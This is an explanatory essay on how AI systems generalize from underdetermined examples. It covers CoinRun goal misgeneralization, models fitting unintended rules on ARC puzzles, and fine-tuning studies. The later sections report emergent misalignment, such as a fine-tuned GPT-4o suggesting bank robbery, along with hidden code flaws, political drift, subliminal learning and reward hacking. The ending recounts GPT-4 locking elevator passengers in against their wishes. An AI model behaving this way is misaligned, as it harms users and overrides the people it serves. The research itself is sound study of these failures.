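Alex Rosenberg replied to Fodor in 2013 that biology doesn't need to solve the disjunction problem. In his view, natural selection only removes organisms that do too badly, and differences that never affect survival remain, so there doesn't have to be a precise fact about whether a state of the frog's brain represents flies or flies-or-pellets. He thinks human thoughts are also less precise than the sentences we use to report them.

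Rosenberg allows that we can sometimes tell apart traits that occur together. For example, the molecules that carry oxygen in blood also make it red. We know from chemistry that an animal would suffer if those molecules stopped binding oxygen, but not necessarily if they changed color.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) apply Rosenberg's reply to AI. They reject the idea that an AI has a precise inner goal that explains its behavior, and treat talk of goals as a summary of patterns in what it does. On this view, training only has to produce a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to encounter, which is easier than giving it a precise inner goal. They say such a system is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice.

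In their formal definition, Langosco and colleagues also treat goals as a way of summarizing behavior. They call behavior goal-directed if assuming that it pursues some reward predicts it better than a fixed table of reactions does. They tested this on paths they constructed in a small grid world. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, compared with about 0.07 for mostly random wandering. They admit the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

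Did the CoinRun agent have a precise target before anyone moved the coin? In the training levels the coin was always at the end, so they couldn't show which of the two the agent was aiming for. But a trained network's weights determine how it responds to any input, so the agent's response to a screen with the coin in the middle was already fixed. Moving the coin only revealed it. An agent trained with 2% of the coins moved might play ordinary levels the same way and still respond differently to that screen.

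Behavior doesn't fully settle what an agent is aiming at. If a frog snaps at a pellet, it may be aiming at black dots, or aiming at flies and making a mistake. Maria's evening coffee might reflect either a preference or a habit. Similarly, the CoinRun agent might have been aiming for coins but mistakenly expected them at the end of the level.

The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. On 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. This is some evidence against the idea that the agent was looking for coins in the wrong place.

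The actor and the critic didn't have the same target. The critic's estimate peaked just before the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Since "get to the wall" describes the critic and "move right" describes the actor, there may be no precise answer to what the whole agent was aiming at. Rosenberg's reply seems right to that extent. But neither description includes the coin, so the vagueness doesn't support the claim that the agent had the intended goal.

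Belrose and Pope's reassurance depends on knowing which situations a system is likely to encounter. On the original levels, the agent behaved as its designers wanted, and nothing in its play would have suggested that it was pursuing the wrong goal. A vague goal does no harm while every interpretation of it leads to the same action, but designers can rely on this only if they know which situations would make the interpretations lead to different actions and can keep the system out of those situations.

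## Grid puzzles solved by rules nobody intended

Chollet (2019) introduced the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) as a test of humanlike general intelligence. Someone solving an ARC puzzle gets only a few examples and can't ask for more, whereas CoinRun's designers could have exposed the rival goal by moving the coin in a few levels.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, up to 30 cells by 30, with ten possible colors. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right.

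Many rules fit any small set of example pairs, so the scoring has to assume that solvers share a bias. Chollet says so and lists the knowledge he expects people to bring. They see the world as made of objects, they understand small numbers and ideas like "largest", and they know some basic geometry, such as lines, symmetry and containment. He originally allowed three attempts at each test grid because some puzzles are slightly ambiguous. He didn't expect a solver to succeed just by picking the simplest program that fits the pairs. The intended rule should be simple when described in terms of objects, numbers and shapes, but as with "grue", a different rule can be the shortest in another vocabulary.

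People who know the intended answer can still disagree about how far the rule extends. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a puzzle with 3×3 grids, where the position of the one gray cell in each row determines the row's new color. Two programmers separately wrote software to generate more examples. One kept the grids at 3×3, while the other allowed wider grids, divided each row into three regions, and let the region with the gray cell determine the color. Both programs fit the original example pairs. When five AI models wrote programs for the rules of 400 such puzzles, only about 3% of their programs worked on the second programmer's broader versions. It would be harsh to call the rest mistaken, since the example pairs included no wider grids.

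### Three models and a person on one puzzle

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, made a simpler set of puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles and each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480. They wanted this variety because a solver can get one grid right without grasping the concept, by using some other strategy that happens to work.

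Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave all 480 items to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the text version, a digit from 0 to 9 stands for each color. In the image version, the models saw pictures, as the human participants had. The models had to state their rule as well as produce the grid, and the researchers sorted the rules into three classes:

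- A *correct-intended* rule fits the example pairs and captures the concept the designers had in mind.
- A *correct-unintended* rule fits the example pairs in some other way.
- An *incorrect* rule doesn't fit the example pairs.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. One person and Claude, which worked from text, each gave almost exactly this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by number of cells, break ties by the digit for their color, and remove the first two. This rule fits every example pair but gave the wrong test grid. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which doesn't fit all the pairs.

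Gemini's rule is a rival function that people looking at the pictures would be very unlikely to consider. The digits were meant to be arbitrary labels for colors, and nothing in a picture makes red come before green.

An unintended rule can also give the right grid. In another puzzle, the solver sees a row of colored cells and has to return the middle color. Claude instead took the digits that appear least often, put them in order, and returned the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. Gemini used a very similar rule, and both got the test grid right. Some invented rows show where Claude's rule and the intended one part ways:

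| Row | Middle color | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 4 7 4 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 8 5 | 8 | 5 |

### How often the models found the intended rule

These are the shares of test grids that the models got right on a single attempt at medium reasoning effort:

| | Text | Images | Images, with Python tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
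| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

(Claude's text score rises to 72.5% if right answers in the wrong format count.)

On text, then, o3 did slightly better than people. The percentages that Beger and colleagues give for the rules in o3's 77.1% run correspond to these counts, with one rule left unclassified:

| o3's stated rule | Right grid | Wrong grid |
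|---|---|---|
| Correct-intended | 253 | 9 |
| Correct-unintended | 83 | 53 |
| Incorrect | 34 | 47 |

When o3 produced the intended rule, its grid was right 97% of the time. When it produced an unintended rule that fit all the example pairs, its grid was right only 61% of the time. Almost half of its wrong grids came with a rule of this second kind. In those cases, o3 had found a pattern in the examples, but not the one the designers intended.

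When the models could use Python tools, about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% of Claude's and about 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain, because participants described their rule only after getting a grid right, and the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of those descriptions. People also worked from pictures, and some might have noticed patterns in the digits if they had seen the text version.

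The models' unintended rules were often about cells, rows and neighboring digits, whereas people wrote more about objects and shapes. In text versions of puzzles about which shape is at the bottom of a stack, about 71% of the models' correct rules were unintended, compared with an average of about 30% across the concepts.

Accuracy can overstate how well the models grasped the intended rules when the puzzles are given as text, but it understates this when they are given as images. Using tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the image items but got only 29.2% of the grids right. Gemini stated it for 23.5% and got 5.8% right. The models often misread the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place.

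Beger and colleagues also ran a small test of how much the digits matter. They gave a later model, GPT-5.2, the original ARC puzzles with each digit replaced by a symbol such as "?" or "&". Its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. They think the model had become too used to the standard digits in training. That seems likely, although strings of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read.

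### Did the model use the rule it stated?

The models wrote their rules as part of the answer, so a model might have found the grid in some other way and added the rule afterwards. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid that came with it. On puzzles given as text, the two matched in 98.1% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's.

A match doesn't prove that the rule produced the grid, because different rules can produce the same grid. When Claude returned the middle color, "take the middle color" would have matched its answer just as well. Wrong grids are better evidence, because a description invented afterward would have to fit both the mistake and the examples. If a rule fits all the example pairs and also predicts the model's mistake, the model probably used that rule or something close to it.

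A model may also use different rules for the same puzzle on different runs. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the items, and its rules fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. A claim like "o3 solves this puzzle by comparing digits" may therefore be true of only one run.

*PotARCin* tested whether five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, could use each rule in several ways. In separate conversations, the models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one and work backward from an output. The proprietary models got 84–89% of the ordinary test grids right on public ARC puzzles, but the five models passed all the extra tests on only 21–58% of puzzles.

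Beger and colleagues conclude that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. They looked at cases where a model's program passed all of a puzzle's published examples but the model gave a wrong answer in another test. The program and the answer agreed only 21.1% of the time, but low agreement is expected, because a correct program will almost always disagree with a wrong answer. Where the two agreed, the program probably departed from the official rule on new grids, despite fitting every published one, so the model may have been following a rival rule consistently. Where the two disagreed, the model may have settled on a different rule in each conversation.

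### Ten test grids for each puzzle

A rival rule that passes a few test grids may fail on additional ones. In one ConceptARC puzzle, Claude had to find the bottom shape in a stack. It instead chose the color that filled the smallest share of the box around it, a rule that would have passed all three of the puzzle's test grids.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 puzzles with software that combines an arrangement of objects, a way of selecting some of them and an action to perform on them. Each puzzle has three example pairs and ten test grids. The best open-weight model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%. With one test grid per puzzle, the model would often have passed puzzles whose rule it couldn't apply reliably.

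Some of these failures may have been mistakes in applying the right rule. A model that had the right rule but got one grid in ten wrong on average would pass all ten only about 35% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues didn't classify the models' rules, so their results don't show how many failures came from rival rules. Unfair puzzles probably explain few of the failures. The team checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous, and on 68.9% of the puzzles the models between them solved all ten grids.

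The researchers trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles' example pairs. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles when given three pairs per puzzle, and in 58.3% when given 24. The extra pairs rule out more rival rules, but they also give the network more practice, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

They also looked at which puzzles Qwen3.5-27B represents as similar. Partway through the network, puzzles that need the same action, such as recoloring or moving an object, were closer together than other puzzles in 73.4% of comparisons. The figure was 64.5% for puzzles about the same concept, and chance would give 50%. The model therefore seems to group puzzles somewhat differently from the designers. Nobody has shown that it relies on these groupings when it solves a puzzle.

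The models in all three studies are weaker than the best models of late 2026. In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues say that recent models score close to the maximum on the original ARC test, which led to the harder ARC-AGI-2 and the interactive ARC-AGI-3. Scores on the original puzzles normally count only whether the output grid is correct, so they don't show how often the newest models use unintended rules.

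### How four numbers can convey a concept

People regularly learn a concept from a few examples, and it is usually the one the speaker meant. In the late 1990s, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum studied this with a number game. The player sees a few numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as "odd" or "between 30 and 45", and guesses which other numbers fit it.

Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 100 and the player sees 16, 8, 2 and 64. Most people would guess powers of two, although "even numbers" fits equally well. Tenenbaum's explanation starts from the assumption that someone drew the examples at random from the numbers that satisfy the rule. If the rule $h$ covers $|h|$ numbers, each of them has a chance of $1/|h|$ on every draw. The probability of drawing a particular list $X$ of $n$ numbers, all of which fit the rule, is then

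$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

According to the size principle, a rule that covers fewer numbers gives a higher probability to the examples it fits, and its advantage over broader rules grows with every example.

| Rule | Numbers it covers | Likelihood relative to "powers of two" |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | about 1/4,800 |
| Powers of two, from 2 to 64 | 6 | 1 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | about 2.1 |
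| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | about 5.1 |

If the rule in the first row were "even numbers", four random draws would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 times. On a teaching page, the Gureckis Lab calls this a suspicious coincidence.

But the size principle also favors "powers of two except 32" over "powers of two", by about 2 to 1, and it favors a bare list of the four examples even more. Only the prior can exclude these rules. If a player starts out thinking that "powers of two" is 100 times as likely as "powers of two except 32", it is still about 48 times as likely after the four examples. A player who found both rules equally natural would lean toward the one that leaves out 32 until 32 appeared as an example.

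In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) estimates a prior over rules from people's answers. A language model proposes candidate rules in words, and the program weighs each one by this prior and by how well it fits the examples. It can then predict people's judgments about number concepts. This is a sensible way to give a machine human expectations, but it doesn't explain why those expectations suit the world.

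The size principle also depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone picks numbers without regard to the rule and then labels each one yes or no, every rule that fits gives those labels a probability of 1. The 4,800-to-1 advantage disappears, and only the prior separates the remaining rules. Labelled training data are often made this way, as when people collect photographs first and label them afterward. ARC puzzles are similar in one respect, because each rule allows only one output for a given input. Any further information has to come from which inputs the designer chose to show.

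### If a teacher chose the examples

A learner can infer more from an example by assuming that a helpful person chose it. Suppose the rule for picking numbers from 1 to 100 is either "even numbers" or "multiples of ten", and the learner sees only 20. If the number was drawn at random, 20 had a 1 in 50 chance under the first rule and a 1 in 10 chance under the second, so it favors "multiples of ten" by 5 to 1. A teacher who meant "even numbers" would normally avoid 20, because it also fits "multiples of ten", and pick a number like 14. If such a teacher chose a multiple of ten only once in 100 times, seeing 20 would favor "multiples of ten" by 100 to 1.

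This assumption can also help the learner decide whether 32 is an exception. A teacher who meant "powers of two except 32" would expect learners to overlook the exception, and would probably add that 32 does not fit the rule. Suppose the teacher would do this nine times out of ten. Then the four examples without a warning favor the ordinary rule by about 4.8 to 1, whereas with random draws they favored the exception by about 2 to 1.

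But a teacher can only rule out rival rules they think of. Moskvichev and colleagues built their puzzles by hand, using their intuitions about human concepts. Designers who think in colors and shapes have little reason to check whether the digits that encode the colors happen to rise from left to right. People who see the puzzles as pictures miss the same patterns, so the examples teach them well. A model that receives the digits can fit rules the designers never guarded against. If it assumes the examples were well chosen, it may even become more confident in the wrong rule.

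### Which feature a language model picks

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured some of these preferences in GPT-3, which is now very old. They gave the model prompts with 16 labelled examples in which two features predicted the labels equally well. In one prompt, all the reviews labelled 1 were positive and about movies, and all those labelled 0 were negative and about restaurants. They then tested the model on cases where the two features predicted different labels, such as a positive restaurant review.

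Both versions of GPT-3 tested had a strong bias toward sorting reviews by sentiment. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the original version tended to rely on shallow features, such as whether the two sentences shared words. A version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions usually relied on meaning, as the datasets' makers intended. The further training had changed which of two rules the model followed when both fit the examples equally well.

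Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models toward the less expected feature, such as a review's length or its final punctuation mark. The instruction-trained version used that feature in 30.5% of the test cases when the prompt was ambiguous. They tried four changes to the prompt, one at a time:

| Change to the prompt | Cases where the model used the less expected feature |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
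| Half the examples replaced with ones that only this feature explains | 51.6% |
| An instruction to use the feature | 54.7% |
| Labels that name the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 54.9% |
| A one-sentence explanation after each example | 64.3% |

With half the examples replaced, only the less expected feature fit all 16, but the model still used it only about half the time. The explanations worked better on average, even though the examples given with them fit both features. For the original version, the new examples raised use of the less expected feature from 46.9% to 65.5%. One-sentence explanations and labels that name the feature each raised it to just over 60%, whereas instructions lowered it slightly. So words can lead a model to use one feature when the examples fit both, but the wording that works for one model may not work for another.

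## Fine-tuning on narrow examples, with and without a stated reason

Si and colleagues' one-sentence explanations changed which feature GPT-3 used, but only while the explanations were in the prompt. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a rule the model learns from a few hundred examples can affect every later conversation. Since 2025, several teams have fine-tuned models on examples about a single topic and then tested them on other topics.

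### Code with hidden flaws

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The dataset paired 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't disclose them. After training, the model also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The team noticed this by accident when they asked the model whether it was aligned with human values and it answered no.

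This effect is called emergent misalignment. The training examples fit the rules "write insecure code" and "act harmfully" equally well, and the two rules differ only on requests outside the dataset.

The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to consider robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice in the same areas had no such effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse a direct request for something harmful, so the effect isn't simply a loss of refusals.

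Betley and colleagues repeated the experiment on a base model, which is a model straight out of pretraining, before anyone has trained it to act as an assistant. How often it gave misaligned answers depended heavily on the label that the conversation format gave it:

| Label for the model's turns | After training on secure code | After training on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| "User_2" | 1.6% | 5.6% |
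| "Assistant" | 2.6% | 58.2% |

One possible explanation is that an assistant who hides a flaw in someone's code betrays that person, while the same act by a stranger in a chat is weaker evidence of the writer's character.

The most informative control kept the same insecure code but changed the request, so that users asked for insecure code and said they needed it for teaching. The broad effect largely disappeared. Since the answers were the same, the flawed code can't have caused the effect by itself. A helpful assistant wouldn't secretly add a flaw to a user's program, so the model could fit the original examples only by becoming less helpful, at least when writing code. The teaching examples fit the model's existing behavior much better, because a helpful assistant would write flawed code for a teacher who asked for it.

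Betley and colleagues' conclusion that a dataset has to "latently encode malicious intent" to produce emergent misalignment seems too strong. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it by training on answers that only expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some after training on the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions on a public forum, though the most downvoted answers had a larger effect.

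Results like these suggest that fine-tuning may work partly by erasing earlier safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found high rates of emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

### Why the broad rule wins

For a model that already behaves well, the narrow rule is "write insecure code, and otherwise behave as before", which has an extra clause, as "grue" does for a speaker of English. A person might still expect the model to learn it, because it describes the examples more exactly than a broader rule does. Whether the extra clause makes the rule harder for a network to learn is an empirical question.

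Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated it by looking for a narrow solution directly. They added a penalty for changing the model's behavior elsewhere, so that training minimized something like

$$L_{\text{narrow}} + \beta D$$

Here $L_{\text{narrow}}$ is the loss on the narrow examples, $D$ measures how far the model's answers on other topics have moved from the original model's, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With the penalty, the researchers could produce models that gave bad advice in one area without becoming broadly misaligned. So the network can represent the narrow rule, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Zhang and colleagues summarize the work as showing that the general solution was much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* adds that the general solution consistently had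 a lower loss on the narrow data.

Both rules are equally consistent with the examples, but the network came closer to the training answers by becoming generally harmful than by becoming harmful in one area. This resembles the simplicity bias of the small networks trained on truth tables, except that here earlier training has shaped what counts as simple.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution without a penalty by varying the learning-rate schedule while fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice. No schedule clearly improved behavior on other topics without raising the training loss. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. They searched with only one model and one dataset, so their results don't show that ordinary training can never find the narrow rule.

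The narrow examples leave open how the model should answer other questions. The penalty adds this information, because $D$ in effect specifies that the model should answer those questions as before. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares this kind of penalty with three other defenses. One of them mixes safe examples from a general dataset into the training data, which also adds some information about the cases that the narrow examples leave out.

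Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o to find out why general harmfulness would be easy to learn. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after training on bad advice and artificially turned each one up. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment. Turning up the strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better.

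Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Turning up a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text that activates the features, and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

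So before fine-tuning, the network already has a representation of a malicious character, learned from a great deal of human writing. It has probably seen far less about assistants who sabotage code but are decent about everything else. Goodman would have said that general malice is better entrenched. Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments support this. The model received only a score for each answer, which carries much less information than a written example, but rewarding bad advice still produced broad misalignment. They infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify".

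After the model was trained on insecure code, about 200 examples of good behavior were enough to suppress the misalignment completely. This suggests that the insecure code hadn't destroyed the model's earlier behavior, though it doesn't help designers who don't know something is wrong.

### Economics answers that change a model's politics

Nobody would want the narrow rule in the insecure-code dataset either, but in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used examples that a company might really choose. They wrote 200 economics questions and had one AI model answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers were dry, factually defensible and confined to economics, and they all passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The researchers then fine-tuned another model, GPT-4.1, separately on each set of answers.

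An AI judge scored the model's answers on other topics on a political scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on right-leaning answers moved the model's average about 0.19 to the right, and fine-tuning on left-leaning ones moved it about 0.17 to the left. The shift appeared on criminal justice and the environment, and less strongly on everyday matters such as vacation plans. Judges from three other companies gave almost the same pattern. The effect was smaller on an established survey of political opinions, and smaller in Google's Gemma-3 than in GPT-4.1.

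Some answers were extreme. One right-trained model produced the claim that genetic differences cause most of the gap between Black and white IQ scores. A left-trained model produced an argument that real redistribution of power typically requires violence or a credible threat of it, though the researchers had prompted it to make the best case for violent revolution.

These results show how a reasonable guess can differ from what the designers meant. Someone who reads 200 free-market answers and guesses how their writer would vote will probably be right more often than not, so the model's generalization is reasonable as a prediction about the writer. But the designers wanted the model to hold a certain view of economics and hadn't asked it to imitate the kind of person who tends to hold that view.

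However, imitating a person doesn't explain all the results. Graham and colleagues also asked the models about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork or stir clockwise or counterclockwise. The original model chose the "right-hand" option 47% of the time, the right-trained models 54–55% and the left-trained models 39–42%. Conservatives presumably don't turn right at forks more often than other people, so this looks more like an association between words. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what causes the wider effect.

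It is also hard to predict which way a dataset will shift a model's politics. Even the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right. Training on a snobbish taste for classical music moved it right on some topics and left on the environment. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) found no clear liberal or conservative shift after training a model to prefer teams from the coasts or from the South, contrary to its hypothesis.

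Designers can preview the effects of fine-tuning with little effort by putting a few of the examples in a prompt before training. When Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five examples, its answers on economics moved nearly as far as the fine-tuned model's. Its answers on other topics usually moved in the same direction, but much less. Betley and colleagues couldn't produce emergent misalignment this way. A prompt can therefore make fine-tuning look safer than it is in the cases that matter most.

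Adding an equal number of ordinary assistant examples to the training data helped unevenly. The right-trained model kept a significant shift in only two of ten categories, but the left-trained model kept one in all ten, at about half the size.

### The same numbers teach different models different things

People who look hard enough at the economics answers can see which way they lean. Alex Cloud and colleagues found a case in 2025 where there is nothing for a reader to see. They called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

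1. A prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. A second model, the student, trains on about 10,000 of these lists without seeing the prompt about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favorite animal.

In many cases the student then names cats much more often than before. The effect is strongest when teacher and student start out as the same model, and Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason for this. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose both models start with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's preference corresponds to a small change $\delta$ in those weights. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how the model's outputs on the number lists respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by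 about $J\delta$. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta J^{\top} J \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta\theta \approx \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step can't point away from the teacher's change, whatever the training inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs respond differently to changes in those weights, and this is no longer guaranteed.

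*Beyond Owls* (2026) trained student models on a Qwen teacher's answers to everyday requests unrelated to counting. The teacher had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy. A student that started as the same Qwen model became 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters. A Nemotron student, from a different model family, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control trained on an ordinary teacher's answers.

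Later work has weakened the claim that the starting weights have to be identical. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models that differed in starting weights, pretraining data, size or architecture. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that transfer may instead depend on the teacher and student sharing the internal structures that link a preference to small changes in the numbers. Identical starting weights guarantee these shared structures, but similar training might sometimes produce them too.

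*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) shows the dependence on the student more directly, in an experiment without a teacher. Long and Paulo trained models on lists of truly random numbers. They calculated which numbers would push a model toward saying that elephants are its favorite animal, and left out of the training loss any numbers that would push the other way. This changed which animals the models named. But the most effective numbers differed between models, even those with the same training recipe and different random seeds, so whether a number such as 64 favors elephants depends on the network being trained.

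The lists fit both "continue the numbers" and "continue the numbers and prefer elephants", and they fit every other preference too. Nobody could tell from the numbers alone which of these a given model will learn.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports the effect without LoRA, though in base models and with a somewhat different method.

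Nief and colleagues also found that the learned preference depended on context. In one experiment, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, and in 12.9% when there was no system prompt. (A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user's message.)

### Saying the unwanted part out loud

Tan and colleagues used system prompts to control what a model learns. In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. They then put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for the test. The model almost always wrote in English, and it still used capitals, though less consistently than before. When the sentence was about capital letters instead, the model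 wrote in Spanish with normal capitalization.

They call this inoculation prompting, and it also reduces emergent misalignment. They placed the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example of insecure code. When tested without that sentence, the model gave far fewer misaligned answers than one trained on the unmodified examples, but it still wrote insecure code. The same sentence also reduced misalignment from training on the examples of odd artistic tastes.

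Training a model with a prompt that calls it evil makes it less evil. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt makes the examples less surprising, which leaves training with less to change. When a network gives the correct next word a probability $p$, training pushes up that word's score in proportion to $1-p$. Suppose the model would start an answer in Spanish 1% of the time without a prompt and 95% of the time with one. The prompt then reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.05, or to about a twentieth.

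The same explanation fits the teaching control, where the user's request for insecure code for a class already gives a reason for the flaws. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on this dataset behaved much like inoculated ones, so they regard the teaching request as a kind of inoculation.

There is a serious objection, which is that the model may have learned the unwanted behavior after all but made it conditional on the prompt. Every inoculated example includes the prompt, so the examples can't show what to do without it:

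| System prompt | Rule: always answer in Spanish | Rule: answer in Spanish when told to |
|---|---|---|
| "You always speak in Spanish" (training) | Spanish | Spanish |
| None (test) | Spanish | English |

Inoculation works because the model learns the second rule. The designers want that rule here, but a model could also tie its behavior to the prompt for reasons unrelated to the prompt's meaning. In some experiments, training with an irrelevant prompt also weakened a learned behavior once the prompt was removed. If the training examples use thousands of different wordings of the inoculation prompt, the wanted behavior often comes back, but so does some of the unwanted behavior.

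Tan and colleagues found evidence that the prompt's meaning also matters. For insecure code, a prompt about malice and one describing subtle errors in the code both worked. A similarly worded prompt that left out the errors didn't work, nor did a meaningless string of characters. If any fixed prompt could absorb the behavior, all four should have worked. So the objection probably explains part of the effect, and how much seems to vary with the model and the task.

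Tan and colleagues found that other system prompts could still bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models, including a short prompt that only described the model as a writer of code. This surprised them. It suggests that a behavior may still be in a model's weights after the model has been inoculated against it.

### Training on principles and reasons

Besides using an inoculation prompt to describe what they don't want the model to generalize, designers can state what they do want. In 2022, the AI company Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which trains a model with a list of written principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. In the first stage, a model answers a potentially harmful request, a copy of the model criticizes the answer using a randomly chosen principle, and the original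 model revises it. The revised answers become training examples. In the second stage, a model judges which of two answers better follows a principle, and these judgments provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

The principles therefore reach the trained model largely through examples. Another model has to decide what each principle requires in each case, and if its reading is wrong, the examples will be wrong too.

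In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. The earlier version listed separate principles, while the new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. It keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. A reason can help with cases that a list leaves out. "Don't give medical doses" doesn't cover a question about pool chemicals, but "don't give doses, because people could be poisoned" at least suggests an answer.

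Suppose designers instead train a model directly on cases like those in a test of ethical dilemmas. A good score would be consistent with the model having learned "behave well", but also with it having learned the function "behave well in cases that look like this test". Explaining why an answer is right might steer the model toward the first, since the explanation also applies to cases that look nothing like the test. Designers could find out whether it had done so only by trying the model on such cases.

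Some evidence suggests that explanations change what a model learns. Tan and colleagues cite studies in which adding explanatory descriptions during pretraining improved a model's alignment. They also cite a case study in which removing explanatory context increased reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in ways its designers didn't intend. Neither result comes from training on a constitution, so they support that approach only indirectly.

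### Who decides what the principle means?

He and colleagues give an example of a model applying principles to a case the principles' author hadn't thought of. They asked GPT-4 to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a person come to harm through inaction. A passenger told the model that a deadly virus had put the city in lockdown. When a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby, the model locked them inside to protect them. When told that time had passed, it let them out because it judged that confinement was now doing more harm than good.

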